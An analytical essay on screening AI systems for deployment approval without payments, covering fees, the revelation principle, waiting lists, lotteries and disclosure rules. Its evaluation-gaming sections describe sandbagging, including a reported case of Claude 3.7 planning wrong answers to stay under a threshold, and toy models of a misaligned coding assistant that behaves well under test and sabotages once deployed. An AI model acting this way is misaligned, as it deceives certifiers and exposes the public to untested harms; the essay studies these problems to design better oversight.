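# Screening AI systems for deployment without payments: can rules on information stop developers from gaming evaluations?

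## What is the certifier trying to find out, and why can it not pay for the truth?

Approval regulation keeps a product off the market until its maker has shown an official body that it is safe. The United States already regulates aircraft, drugs and nuclear plants this way, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) takes the agencies that oversee them as models for doing the same with advanced AI. The country has no full equivalent for AI yet. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), an executive order of June 2026 created a window for government review before release and classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency. The legal forum Just Security points out that the order sets up no mandatory licensing, but the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that it has become licensing in practice. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect many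 governments to want confidence in a model's safety testing before allowing its deployment.

In the simplest version of the problem, a company (the developer) has built an AI system that writes and runs code, and wants to release it to everyone. A certifier, which may be public or private, evaluates the system and decides whether the developer may deploy it and how widely. The deployment scope can range from a narrow trial to general release. The public lives with the consequences but sees little except the verdict.

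The developer starts out knowing much more about its system than the certifier does. It knows what data it trained the system on, what safety problems arose and how the system did on internal evaluations. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that much of this information never leaves the company. Economists call what an applicant privately knows about itself its type. Here the type is mainly how safe and how capable the system is, and two types are enough for most purposes: a developer with a safe system and a developer with an unsafe one.

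Developers cannot always predict how a new model will behave, as Bengio and colleagues also report, so some of what the certifier wants to know is unknown to everyone. No incentive scheme can get that information from the developer. The certifier can hope to learn only what the developer already knows about whether the system is safe.

### What a fee can do

Screening means offering options so designed that applicants of different types choose differently and thereby reveal themselves. The usual tool is a price, and a two-line example shows how it works:

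- Approval is worth 100 to a developer with a safe system, and 30 to a developer with an unsafe one, which will cause an accident and lose its licence early.
- The certifier charges 50 for approval, and only developers with safe systems apply.

The certifier can tell the two types of developer apart without inspecting anything. Any fee between 30 and 100 achieves this, since both types apply below 30 and neither applies above 100. Within that range the rule is incentive-compatible, meaning that no developer gains by pretending to be the other type. The fee is a transfer, the general term for a payment in either direction between certifier and developer that shapes incentives.

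*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a working scheme for AI. A provider pays a fee to enter the market and then earns money under a licence. The regulator limits how much the provider may charge based on the evidence it collects about the model, and sets the terms so that a compliant provider can expect to earn back the fee but a non-compliant one cannot. In one experiment, the fee was 15 and the ceiling on the licence was 250. An image classifier that relied on a photograph's background to tell water birds from land birds never recovered its fee, while a classifier trained to resist that shortcut reached the ceiling.

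Even when payments are possible, private information can prevent mutually beneficial trades. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the 2007 economics award, which honoured the founders of this theory, gives the example of a piano sale. The seller and buyer each know only what the piano is worth to themselves, somewhere between 0 and 1 with every value equally likely. Each tries to shift the price in their own favour. Under the best rule anyone could design, they trade only when the buyer values the piano at least 0.25 more than the seller does, so some sales that would benefit both never happen. A certifier that could charge fees would have an easier job than one that cannot, but its screening would still be imperfect.

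### Asking without paying

Utility is non-transferable when paying or charging one party cannot offset another party's gain. If the fee in the example is removed, both types of developer apply and describe their systems as safe, so the certifier has to treat them alike, which economists call pooling. It can either approve both, which releases the unsafe system, or refuse both, which keeps the safe one from being deployed.

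If the certifier cannot sort developers by asking each one its type, with the consequences of each answer fixed in advance, then no more elaborate procedure will work either, whether it uses interviews, sworn statements or a choice among application forms. This follows from the revelation principle, which Allan Gibbard first formulated in 1973 and Roger Myerson later developed in its most general form. Suppose some elaborate procedure did sort developers, with each type making the moves that suited it best. The certifier could instead ask every developer for its type and make that type's moves on its behalf. A developer who lied would get the other type's moves, which it could have made under the old procedure but chose not to. Honesty is therefore optimal in the simple version, and the outcome is the same.

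Simply asking the developer fails in this case. Let *q*(safe) be the chance of approval for a developer who answers "safe", and *q*(unsafe) the chance for one who answers "unsafe". Both types want approval, and nothing else is at stake. A developer with an unsafe system will answer honestly only if *q*(unsafe) is at least as large as *q*(safe), and a developer with a safe system only if *q*(safe) is at least as large as *q*(unsafe). The two chances must then be equal, so the answer has no effect on the decision. A fee changes this result because the two types disagree about whether approval is worth 50.

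The certifier can tell the types apart without money in two ways. The first is to attach a consequence to each answer that some types mind more than others. In the pollution-control example on the Nobel Prize's page *The Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences in Memory of Alfred Nobel*, regulators must make companies that claim high costs of cutting emissions keep their activity low, because otherwise every company would make the same claim. For AI, the certifier could vary the scope of deployment. It could also use delay, as waiting lists do, although Che (2026), in *Dynamic Market Design*, stresses that waiting wastes something of value, while a payment only transfers it. The second way is to use evidence, because types can differ in what they can show as well as in what they want.

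### Why the fee may be out of reach

One reason the certifier might not simply charge the 50 is that a fee would have to be enormous to change a developer's behavior. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars, with the largest training runs on course to pass a billion by 2027, and a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious rival. Fees can be enormous too, so this argument is weak on its own. It holds only where the certifier has no power to charge that much or the developer could not pay.

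Harm to third parties is a more serious obstacle, because it can remove the difference in value that made the fee work. In the example, an unsafe system was worth only 30 to its developer, against 100 for a safe one, because we assumed the developer would lose its licence after an accident. But many of the harms fall on other people, and they can be diffuse, late or hard to trace. When someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, an example from Bengio and colleagues, the harm falls on the victim. If the developer loses nothing, approval of the unsafe system may be worth 100 as well, or 120 if the company saved money on safety work. Then any fee high enough to keep out the unsafe system also keeps out the safe one.

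The certifier could also pay developers to withdraw their applications. If it offered 40, the developer with the unsafe system, who expects 30 from approval, would take the money, and the developer with the safe system would turn it down. In theory, this sorts developers as well as the fee did, but it would reward companies for building something dangerous and encourage others to do the same. Few people would accept that from a regulator.

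None of this rules out payments. Liability law, for example, could restore the missing gap by making developers bear the harm they cause, though it remains unclear whether existing liability rules suit general-purpose AI. Non-transferable utility is therefore a working assumption that still needs testing against fines, liability and current law. Under that assumption, the certifier must rely on evidence and on rules about who learns what.

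### Three ways to game an evaluation

Evidence helps most when nobody can fake it. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) build their theory on the asymmetry that a system can hide capability by underperforming but cannot fake capability it lacks. In their terms, an applicant can withhold a certificate but not counterfeit one. If safety tests had this property, and every developer with a safe system showed its certificate, the certifier could approve those who showed one and reject the rest.

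Gaming spoils this. It means moving an evaluation result in the applicant's favor without a corresponding change in what the evaluation is meant to measure.

Fitting the system to the test is the form of gaming people usually have in mind. Some smartphones carry software that raises performance while a common benchmark is running. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode until the test was over. Gaming can be less blatant with AI. Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions that a model can answer by shortcuts, and training for such questions raises the model's score but improves little else.

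Selective disclosure means showing favourable results and withholding the others. A developer who runs a safety evaluation under ten settings and submits only the best run has reported nothing false. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares AI firms to banks, which tend to game their supervisors' stress tests, and warns that AI firms may have considerable leeway to manipulate the information they share.

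Sandbagging, by contrast, is deliberate underperformance, by the system or its developer, to appear less capable. It is advantageous whenever a high score brings restrictions. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a case in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 had read that strong performance in biology would prevent its deployment. In its written reasoning, the model planned to give some wrong answers to stay under a 50% threshold. It then suspected that the real test might be of its honesty, and it submitted the correct answers.

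Bergemann and colleagues assume that an agent can hold something back but cannot counterfeit a certificate. This allows for selective disclosure and sandbagging, which both consist of holding something back, but rules out fitting, which amounts to counterfeiting. Results that rest on the assumption therefore do not cover fitting, the form of gaming that certifiers probably worry about most.

### Who tells whom

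A certifier without fees can still control some information through disclosure rules, which are commitments about what one party tells another. Three directions of information flow matter here.

What the certifier tells the developer about the test most directly affects fitting, because a developer cannot train towards questions it has never seen. The National Security Agency's classified benchmarks are a real-world attempt to keep the questions secret. Secrecy could also make sandbagging harder, since it is difficult to score just under an unknown threshold.

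Selective disclosure happens when the developer chooses what to show the certifier. A rule might require every result from every run, or it might leave the choice to the developer and let the certifier draw conclusions from what is missing. Fuller access could also expose the other two forms of gaming. The training data may contain the test questions, and internal results may be inconsistent with a poor score on the day of the evaluation.

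What the certifier tells the public affects developers indirectly, by changing what they gain from a result. If the public learns only "pass" or "fail", a developer just short of the pass mark has a strong reason to fit its system to the test, while a developer well above it has none. Published scores give developers at every level a reason to fit their systems to the test, though they also give those who sell on capability a reason not to sandbag. A public list of the results each applicant declined to submit would give developers some reason not to disclose selectively. The three directions also affect each other, because developers read what the public reads, and a detailed report on one system gives the next applicant a hint. Certifiers can also withhold the rules themselves. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, observed in October that the US government had not released its review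 framework, so it was unclear even which models the framework covers.

### When the system itself is strategic

In the Volkswagen case, the deception came from people. Engineers wrote the software, and the company stood to gain. Kovařík and colleagues find that the same was true of most past cases of this kind, but they also collect some where the deception did not start with people. In one, researchers used human feedback to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, and without anyone intending it, the hand learned to make the human judges think it was grasping the object. An AI system that pursues its own aims and detects that it is being evaluated could do such things systematically and without its developer's knowledge.

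To show how this affects testing, they imagine a coding assistant that is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. The company runs 1,000 tests, deploys the assistant only if it finds no sabotage, and then uses it for 10,000 tasks. If a misaligned assistant sabotaged 1% of tasks whether or not it was being tested, a clean record would reduce the odds of misalignment from even to less than 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned assistant that can recognise tests behaves well until deployment, so a clean record is no evidence that it is aligned. In an intermediate case, the assistant can adjust its strategy but cannot tell tests from real work. If it gains nothing from behaving well once deployed, its best plan is to sabotage about one task in a thousand. It then has a 37% chance of passing all the tests and, if deployed, would sabotage about ten tasks.

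More testing does not always help. If a misaligned assistant can count on eventually seeing an unmistakable sign that it is in real use, it can behave perfectly until then, and extra tests will catch nothing. Kovařík and colleagues say that these are toy models, and the figures depend on the assumed payoffs. The results' dependence on whether the system can tell a test from real use deserves more weight, especially since Bengio and colleagues report that models now make that distinction more often.

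The difference between a strategic developer and a strategic system matters in practice to a certifier. Keeping the questions secret stops a developer from training towards them, but a system may still recognise that it is being tested. A developer may also be honest but wrong because its system has fooled it, and then even a perfectly incentive-compatible rule will elicit a sincere but mistaken report. The two also differ in how they can be rewarded. Bergemann and colleagues, who treat the AI system itself as the party with a private type, point out that a designer need not spend any money to raise the reward in a system's training. A certifier has no comparable reward to offer a company.

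## How do waiting lists sort applicants when nobody can pay?

Hospitals use waiting lists rather than auctions to allocate donated kidneys, and cities do the same for subsidised apartments. These lists can be very long. *Dynamic Matching in Overloaded Waiting Lists* (Leshno, 2022) cites figures showing that more than 90,000 people in the United States were waiting for a kidney at the end of 2016.

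Like a fee, a wait burdens applicants, and those who want the item badly will tolerate a longer one. In principle, a wait can therefore limit the number of takers to the number of items and select the applicants who value them most, as a price does. But waiting, unlike a fee, benefits nobody. Economists have worked out the consequences for housing, organs and call centres. Whether developers of safe AI systems would tolerate more delay than developers of unsafe ones is a separate question.

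### Why lines grow too long

Che builds the survey *Dynamic Market Design* around a model from queueing theory. Applicants and items arrive at random, at average rates of λ and μ per unit of time. An item is worth *v* to an applicant, and each unit of time in line reduces the applicant's payoff by *c*, so someone who gets an item after waiting time *t* ends up with *v* − *ct*. Walking away yields zero. In the examples below, an item that arrives when nobody is waiting goes to waste.

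The designer has three tools. Admission control determines who may join the line and who must leave it. The priority rule determines who gets the next item. The disclosure rule determines what the designer tells applicants about the line when they arrive and while they wait. The designer cannot force anyone to join or to stay.

Suppose for now that all applicants are alike. Each gains 5 from receiving an item and loses 1 per unit of time spent waiting. On average, one applicant and one item arrive per unit of time. Everyone can see the line, and items are given out first come, first served. The person in place *k* waits for *k* items, which takes *k* units of time on average, and so loses *k* on average by waiting. The fifth person breaks even on average and joins, but a sixth would lose by joining, so the line grows to at most five.

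We can judge this outcome by its long-run average welfare. Because applicants and items arrive equally often, the line spends equal time at every length from zero to its maximum. When *k* people are waiting, they receive items worth 5 per unit of time and together lose *k* by waiting, for a net gain of 5 − *k*. When the line is empty, the gain is zero. With a maximum length of five, average welfare is (0 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0)/6, or 5/3.

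If the designer turns people away once two are waiting, average welfare rises to (4 + 3)/3, or 7/3. Caps of one, three and four give 2, 9/4 and 2, so two is the best cap.

The line grows too long because people who join ignore the delay they cause others. The fifth person loses nothing by joining but makes the line longer for later arrivals. Naor identified this problem in 1969, and a cap on admissions solves it.

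Hassin proposed a different remedy in 1985, giving each item to the most recent arrival. Newcomers then always join, and the person who has waited longest must decide whether to give up. That person is last in priority, so staying delays nobody else, and their own wait is the only one they need to weigh. In theory, this produces the same line length as the best cap. But Che points out that people could leave and rejoin to regain their priority, and that they tend to resent later arrivals overtaking them.

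Information is a weaker remedy for overcrowding. Suppose the designer cannot refuse anyone and can only advise people to leave when two are already waiting. An applicant who understands the policy will see that the average loss from waiting is 3 and the item is worth 5, and will join anyway. *Information Design for Congested Social Services* (Anunrojwong, Iyer and Manshadi, 2020) shows that advice works better when some users have no alternative and always join. The line can then become so long that "leave" is good advice for everyone else. With enough of these high-need users, advice alone can do as well as an authority that knows everyone's need and decides who may enter.

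### When the line is too short

A designer may also want more people to wait than are willing to. A clinic, for instance, loses money on every unfilled appointment. Suppose applicants and items still arrive at a rate of one per unit of time, but an item is now worth only 1.5*c*, just enough to justify waiting one and a half units of time.

If applicants can see the line, someone who finds it empty expects to wait one unit of time and joins. Someone who sees one person ahead expects to wait two units, which would lower their payoff by 2*c*, and refuses. The line therefore never holds more than one person. It is empty half the time, and half of the items go to waste.

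The designer can do better by hiding the length of the line. The designer tells applicants to join when nobody or one person is waiting, and turns them away when two are. An applicant who is told to join doesn't know whether nobody or one person is waiting, and the two cases are equally likely. The expected wait is (1 + 2)/2, or 1.5, which exactly offsets the value of the item, so the applicant is just willing to join. The line is now empty only a third of the time.

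If a person would join after hearing any one of several messages, they would also join after hearing that one of them is true, without hearing which. Merging the messages therefore never makes people less willing to join, and it can make them more willing by combining good news with bad.

Hiding the line benefits the provider at the applicants' expense. With a visible line, applicants as a group gain 0.5*c* per unit of time whenever somebody is waiting, which is half the time. With a hidden line, they gain 0.5*c* when one person is waiting and lose 0.5*c* when two are, so on average they gain nothing.

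### Keeping people in line

Applicants who join the line can still leave later. In the example with the hidden line, every priority rule gives the same expected wait of 1.5 at the start, because the rule affects only who waits, not how many. But what applicants learn as they wait depends on the rule.

Under first come, first served, an applicant who has waited for some time may have moved up, but the fact that they are still waiting means they probably started second. The first effect is stronger here. After a time *t* without an item, the chance of still being second is 1/(2 + *t*), and the expected remaining wait is 1 + 1/(2 + *t*). This wait starts at 1.5, drops to 1.25 after two units of time and keeps falling towards 1, so an applicant who was willing to join is also willing to stay.

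When the designer picks a waiting applicant at random for each item, an applicant's expected remaining wait depends on whether somebody else is in line, not on seniority. As the applicant waits, the probability that somebody else is in line rises from 50% towards 73%, and the expected remaining wait rises from 1.5 towards 1.58. Since the item is worth only 1.5*c*, the applicant gives up. When the designer serves the latest arrival first, an applicant who is still waiting has probably been overtaken, and the expected remaining wait rises from 1.5 towards 2.6.

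Che illustrates the reason with three applicants who wait 1.5, 1.5 and 2 units of time under first come, first served. If the same people and items arrived at the same times but people were served in a different order, the waits could be 0.5, 0.5 and 4. The average is 5/3 in both cases, but in the second, anyone still waiting after 0.5 units has missed both short waits and faces another 3.5. Waits vary less under first come, first served than under any other order, so people are less likely to learn midway that they were unlucky.

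Che and Tercieux (2023), in *Optimal Queue Design*, generalize this. For any weighting of the provider's profit against the applicants' welfare, the best system caps the line, serves people in order of arrival and tells them only whether to join and stay. The result assumes that applicants are alike, that each extra minute of waiting is as bad for them as the one before, and that arrivals and service satisfy a regularity condition. Part of that condition is that each additional person in line raises the maximum rate of service by no more than the previous one did. They also show that every other priority rule does strictly worse in at least one environment satisfying the condition, whatever the designer tells applicants.

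In this example, the item is worth exactly the expected wait, and a designer who wants the longest possible line will always push applicants to that point. A designer who cares only about applicants can keep the expected wait below the item's value. In the first example, with items worth 5 and a cap of two, even an applicant whom a newcomer has overtaken expects to wait only three more units of time and will stay. The priority rule then matters much less than the cap.

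### When everyone can see the line

Leshno argues for random order in a setting where applicants know their position. Under first come, first served, the expected wait is 1 for an applicant who finds nobody waiting and 2 for one who finds somebody. If the line holds at most two people, random order changes these waits to 4/3 and 5/3. A second applicant would then join the line for an item worth 1.8*c*, but would have refused under first come, first served. Random order shifts some of the surplus from people who arrive when nobody is waiting to people who arrive when somebody is.

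In Leshno's model, applicants wait for two kinds of item, A and B, and each applicant prefers one of them. The list is so overloaded that someone always takes each item immediately. Total waiting time is the same whoever takes it, because someone else always remains in line, so the only loss occurs when applicants get the kind they like less.

An applicant who is offered the wrong kind can accept it or keep waiting. Under first come, first served, the wait for an A item grows with the number of people already holding out for one. A chance run of B items raises that number, so people who would prefer A settle for B even if the two kinds are equally common in the long run. Leshno proposes letting those who decline join a pool for their preferred kind, in which each has the same chance at the next item. This evens out the expected wait and reduces mismatches. Leshno also criticizes housing authorities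 that discourage applicants from declining offers, because someone who declines an unsuitable apartment lets another person have it sooner.

This is consistent with Che and Tercieux, who allow the designer to hide the line. Leshno finds that hiding it helps in the overloaded list too, as long as applicants learn only whether to wait for their preferred kind of item or accept the other. The choice between the two priority rules thus depends largely on whether the designer can hide the line. *Equity and Efficiency in Dynamic Matching* gives another reason to randomise, finding that ranking people strictly by points for time waited makes their chances of ever getting an item more unequal than any other rule that favours earlier arrivals does.

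### Sorting by willingness to wait

If all applicants value the item equally, choosing between them gains little. Suppose instead that their values range from 0 to 1 and that each applicant alone knows their own value. Suppose also that more than one applicant arrives for each item, and that the market is large enough for chance fluctuations to average out.

By the revelation principle, it is enough to consider rules that ask applicants for their value. Let *X*(*v*) be the chance that someone who reports *v* gets an item, and *W*(*v*) the expected wait. The rule is incentive-compatible if, for every true value *v* and every false report *v′*,

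*vX*(*v*) − *cW*(*v*) ≥ *vX*(*v′*) − *cW*(*v′*).

The left side is the payoff from honesty and the right side is the payoff from lying. Applicants can also walk away, so the left side must be at least zero.

Without waiting, the designer is as stuck as the certifier who simply asks developers whether their systems are safe. With waiting, the designer can offer a better chance at the price of a longer wait. Take a high value *v* and a low value *v′*. The high-value applicant must not want to pretend to be the low-value one, and the reverse must hold too. Together the two constraints give

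*v*[*X*(*v*) − *X*(*v′*)] ≥ *c*[*W*(*v*) − *W*(*v′*)] ≥ *v′*[*X*(*v*) − *X*(*v′*)].

The better chance must be worth at least the extra wait to the high-value applicant, and at most the extra wait to the low-value one. Since *v* is larger than *v′*, both conditions can hold only if the high-value applicant's chance is at least as good as the low-value applicant's. An incentive-compatible rule therefore cannot give applicants a worse chance because they want the item more.

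Suppose the designer cares only about allocative efficiency, meaning the total value of the items to the people who receive them. The items should then go to the applicants with the highest values. If ρ applicants arrive for each item, and *F*(*v*) is the share of applicants with values up to *v*, the cutoff *ṽ* must satisfy

ρ[1 − *F*(*ṽ*)] = 1,

so that exactly as many people lie above the cutoff as there are items. The wait must be *ṽ*/*c*, which leaves someone at the cutoff indifferent between joining and walking away. People above the cutoff join and people below it do not.

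The designer can achieve this without asking anyone for their value, because an ordinary first-come-first-served line settles at a wait of *ṽ*/*c*. If the wait were shorter, more people would join than there are items, and the line would grow. If it were longer, fewer would join and the line would shrink.

### Why a lottery can be better

Suppose 1.5 applicants arrive for each item and their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two thirds of applicants can get an item, so the cutoff is 1/3. Those who join have values between 1/3 and 1, averaging 2/3. Each loses 1/3 to waiting, because everyone in line waits equally long. With one item arriving per unit of time, welfare is 2/3 − 1/3, or 1/3 per unit of time.

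A lottery with no waiting gives each applicant a two-thirds chance. The average winner values the item at only 1/2, but nobody pays anything for it, so welfare is 1/2 per unit of time. Sorting adds 1/6 to the value of the items and costs 1/3 in waiting. (Che gives the two results as 2/9 and 1/2, but 2/9 is welfare per applicant. The corresponding figure for the lottery is 1/3.)

Whether the lottery is better depends on how values are distributed. An applicant with a value of zero gets a payoff of zero. The payoff then rises with *v* at the rate *X*(*v*), the chance of getting an item, because a higher value benefits the applicant only if an item arrives. Improving the chances of applicants at some value *v* also raises the payoffs of everyone above *v*, because they could now gain more by claiming to have the value *v*, and the designer has to shorten their wait to keep them reporting truthfully.

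A share 1 − *F*(*v*) of applicants benefits in this way, while the number of people at *v* who receive the better chance is proportional to the density *f*(*v*). Each item that goes to people at *v* thus adds

(1 − *F*(*v*))/*f*(*v*)

to total welfare. For evenly spread values this is simply 1 − *v*. An item adds 0.8 if it goes to people with a value of 0.2, and only 0.1 if it goes to people with a value of 0.9. The designer would like to favour those who want the item least, but incentive compatibility rules that out. The best remaining option is to give everyone the same chance, which is complete pooling.

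In general, a lottery maximises the applicants' welfare if the hazard rate, *f*(*v*)/(1 − *F*(*v*)), rises with *v*. The hazard rate is the density of applicants at value *v* among those with values of at least *v*. Che shows that the result still holds when the designer also gives weight to a provider who earns a fixed profit per item, since the provider does not care who gets each item.

Under a waiting list, everyone who gets an item gives up value equal to the cutoff by waiting, so the average net benefit per item is the recipients' average value minus the cutoff. Under a lottery, it is the average value of all applicants. In the example, values above the cutoff of 1/3 exceed it by 1/3 on average, so a waiting list yields 1/3 per item and a lottery yields 1/2.

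Waiting can instead beat a lottery if a few applicants have very high values. Suppose the share of applicants with values above *v* is 1/(1 + *v*)², a distribution with no upper limit and a falling hazard rate. The average value is 1. With 1.5 applicants per item, the cutoff is about 0.22, and values above the cutoff exceed it by about 1.22 on average, which is more than the lottery's average of 1. Everyone in line loses the same small amount by waiting, and the few applicants with very high values are sure to get items.

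### Where the lottery result came from

The idea is older than the work on waiting lists. Che traces it to a 1992 paper by McAfee and McMillan on bidders who collude in an auction. If these bidders cannot pay one another, they may do best to pick the winner at random instead of competing.

Hartline and Roughgarden (2008), in *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning*, reached the same result for computer networks. A network often cannot charge its users, but it can delay their traffic or make their computers do pointless calculations, which amounts to burning money. In their first example, two users want access that only one can have. An auction gives it to the user with the higher value, *v*₁, who must burn an amount equal to the other's value, *v*₂, leaving a net benefit of *v*₁ − *v*₂. A coin toss yields (*v*₁ + *v*₂)/2 on average, which is better whenever *v*₁ is less than three times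 *v*₂. With values of 10 and 6, the auction yields 4 and the coin toss 8, but if the lower value is 2, the auction yields 8 and the coin toss 6.

For many users with independent values from the same distribution, they prove that a lottery is optimal if the hazard rate rises and that the auction is optimal if it falls. If the hazard rate rises in some places and falls in others, the best rule sorts people over some ranges of values and pools them over others. They also measure how much value is lost because nobody receives the payments. In the worst case, the best money-burning scheme keeps a share of the total possible value that shrinks only with the logarithm of the number of users. Without any payments, burnt or otherwise, the share can shrink in proportion to the number of users, so always using a lottery can sometimes lose much more value.

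*What money canʼt buy* (Condorelli, 2012) extended the analysis to items of different quality and to applicants who differ in ways the designer can see. With rising hazard rates, the designer should rank applicants by the average value among people with the same visible characteristics, and ignore how long they would wait. This priority list becomes a lottery when all applicants look the same to the designer.

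*No Screening is More Efficient with Multiple Objects* (Noda and Okada, 2024) finds that the case for costly screening weakens further when there are many kinds of item, even though screening could also help match people to the items they like best. Someone who can choose among many options will probably find a good one even without screening, so fewer people are left with a low value for their best option. In one simulation, there are twice as many people as items, and values come from a distribution with a falling hazard rate. Full screening is optimal with one kind of item, but with three or more, letting people choose in an arbitrary order without screening does better. The advantage is smaller if a person who likes one kind tends to like them all, because variety then does less to help each person find something they value.

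They also show exactly when screening is useless in a market with very many participants, provided that values for different items are independent and their distribution meets a further restriction. Screening is useless if and only if, at every possible cutoff, the values above the cutoff exceed it on average by no more than the average of all values. This condition is the comparison made above between the line and the lottery, and it is somewhat easier to satisfy than a rising hazard rate.

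All of these results count a unit of one person's payoff the same as a unit of anyone else's. Dworczak (2023), in *Equity-efficiency trade-off in quasi-linear environments*, lets the designer give some people more weight. A government has a fixed sum to hand out and can either give everyone the same amount or pay more to people who go through an ordeal, such as queueing or filling out forms. The ordeal is better if the people who find it least costly in money terms need money more than twice as much as the average person. It wastes time or effort, but it directs help to people whom the government could not otherwise identify.

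The designer may also care about something other than the applicants' own gains. *Market and non-market mechanisms for the optimal allocation of scarce resources* (Condorelli, 2013) gives the example of flu vaccines. They do the most good in people who meet many others during the working day, but wealthier people will pay more for them and probably meet fewer. Selling the vaccines would then allocate them to the wrong people, and a lottery would do better. The model is about money, but the same problem can arise with waiting. A line selects people who are willing to wait a long time, whether because they value the item highly or because they give up little by waiting, and these may not be the people the designer wants to reach.

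### Hiding the quality of what is on offer

Hiding the quality of items can make a waiting list work like a lottery. Suppose 1.5 items arrive for every 1.5 applicants, but a third of the items are worthless. If applicants can see which ones are worthless and can decline them without losing their place, they will wait for a good item. The line grows until waiting reduces each applicant's payoff by 1/3, as before, and welfare is 1/3 per unit of time. If applicants cannot tell the items apart, every offer has a two-thirds chance of being good, so they have no reason to decline it and wait for another. Welfare is then 1/2, the same as with the lottery.

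*Optimal Allocation via Waitlists* (Ashlagi, Monachou and Nikzad, 2025) generalises this to many levels of quality. The designer divides the range of quality into intervals and tells each applicant only which interval an item falls into. Applicants receive offers in order of arrival and can decline without losing their place. No incentive-compatible rule in the paper's model does better, even if applicants must answer detailed questions about their preferences.

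A designer who cares about getting the best items to the people who value quality most will use narrower intervals, which disclose more. One who gives more weight to welfare, after subtracting the burden of waiting, will use wider intervals.

A small example shows the trade-off. Three items and three applicants arrive per unit of time. The items have qualities of 0, 1/2 and 1, and the applicants' values are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. An item is worth its quality times the applicant's value to that applicant.

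| What applicants learn about an item | Total value of items | Cost of waiting | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its exact quality | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Only whether it is worthless | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Nothing | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

When applicants know each item's exact quality, those who value quality most wait 1/2 for the best item, and those in the middle wait 1/6 for the second-best. If they learn only whether an item is worthless, the two better items form one group with an average quality of 3/4, and everyone who wants one waits 1/4. Some of the best items then go to people who value quality less, but the reduction in total waiting more than makes up for this.

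With evenly spread values, the middle row is never strictly the best choice. A designer should disclose everything if they give more weight to total value than to welfare, and nothing if they give more weight to welfare. Other distributions make partial disclosure optimal. In *Optimal Dynamic Allocation*, an earlier version of the work, Ashlagi, Monachou and Nikzad (2022) link the best disclosure rule to the distribution's hazard rate. If the hazard rate first rises and then falls, and applicants' payoffs have a suitably simple form, the designer should merge the lower qualities and disclose the higher ones. This fits the earlier logic, since waiting is worthwhile only among the people with the highest values.

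The scheme works only if the designer can keep applicants from finding out the quality for themselves. A family that can visit an apartment before accepting it will learn more about its quality than the interval reveals, and can then hold out for a better one.

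## Would making developers wait separate safe systems from unsafe ones?

A waiting list screens well when the people it is meant to serve are the ones willing to wait longest. A certifier could similarly delay every approval in the hope that developers with unsafe systems give up. This works only if delay hurts those developers more than it hurts developers with safe systems, relative to what each stands to gain, and the waiting-list models don't guarantee that.

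### How certification differs from a waiting list

Much of the theory of waiting lists concerns what the designer should hide from applicants. But developers know things about their systems that the certifier doesn't, and hiding the length of the line from developers does not reveal what they know.

Apartments and kidneys are also scarce, so someone has to go without, but the number of approvals need not be limited. If ten developers apply with safe systems, the certifier can approve all ten, and if ten apply with unsafe ones, it should refuse all ten. A lottery for apartments at least fills them, but a lottery for approvals would turn away safe systems for no reason and let some unsafe ones through.

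The most damaging difference is that in most waiting-list models, an apartment should go to the applicant who values it most, whereas the developer who values deployment most may not have a safe system. Developers gain mainly profit from deployment, and an unsafe system can be as profitable as a safe one when the harm falls on other people.

### Waiting selects the most eager

Let *B*ₛ be the value of deployment to a developer with a safe system, and *B*ᵤ its value to a developer with an unsafe one. Waiting costs either developer *c* per unit of time. A developer who reports a safe system gets approval with probability *X*ₛ, and one who reports an unsafe system with probability *X*ᵤ, each after some expected wait *W*. The payoff, *BX* − *cW*, has the same form as for someone waiting for an apartment, so honesty imposes the same two conditions. Adding them cancels all the waiting terms and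 leaves

(*B*ᵤ − *B*ₛ)(*X*ᵤ − *X*ₛ) ≥ 0.

If the unsafe system is worth more to its developer than the safe one is to its developer, the first bracket is positive, so the second cannot be negative. The certifier must then approve the unsafe system at least as often as the safe one, however it sets the waits. This rule was harmless or even welcome for apartments, but it can be disastrous here because the constraints don't include safety.

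Suppose *c* is 1, *B*ₛ is 10 and *B*ᵤ is 6. The certifier announces that it will approve anyone who waits 8 units of time. The developer with the safe system waits because it would gain 2, while the developer with the unsafe system doesn't because it would lose 2. Any wait from 6 to 10 separates them, if a developer who would just break even does what the certifier wants.

The shortest wait that separates the two systems, 6, uses up more than half the value of the safe system to its developer, leaving 4. Approving both systems without a wait would give the two developers 16 in total, so sorting by delay is better for society only if the unsafe system would harm everyone else by more than 12.

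If the values are swapped, so that *B*ₛ is 6 and *B*ᵤ is 10, the certifier needs a wait of at least 10 to keep the unsafe system out, but the developer with the safe system leaves after 6. Any wait between 6 and 10 attracts only the developer with the unsafe system. The certifier can't exploit this by refusing everyone who is willing to wait 8 units, because nobody would wait for a certain refusal.

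If the two values are equal, both developers rank every combination of approval and delay the same way. The certifier could offer two options that each developer likes equally and hope that each picks the intended one, but neither developer would have any reason to.

Replacing the wait with a fee would not help, because the fee would cancel from the sum in the same way. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, proves this more generally for goods whose use harms other people. Two buyers who enjoy the good equally but do different amounts of harm face the same choice under any price schedule, so a regulator can learn about harm only through its relationship to how much buyers want the good.

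Kang then considers a regulator that knows the average harm and wants the best guarantee in the worst case. If the keenest buyers tend to do less harm, the regulator should set a uniform tax equal to the average harm. If they tend to do more, or if the regulator doesn't know, it should cap how much anyone may consume, because a tax leaves the keenest buyers consuming the most, and in the worst case they do all the harm. By the same reasoning, a certifier that knows nothing about how profit and danger are related should hesitate to approve systems based on how eager their developers are. The worst-case standard is cautious, though, and a regulator with good data could often do better.

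### When delay only postpones revenue

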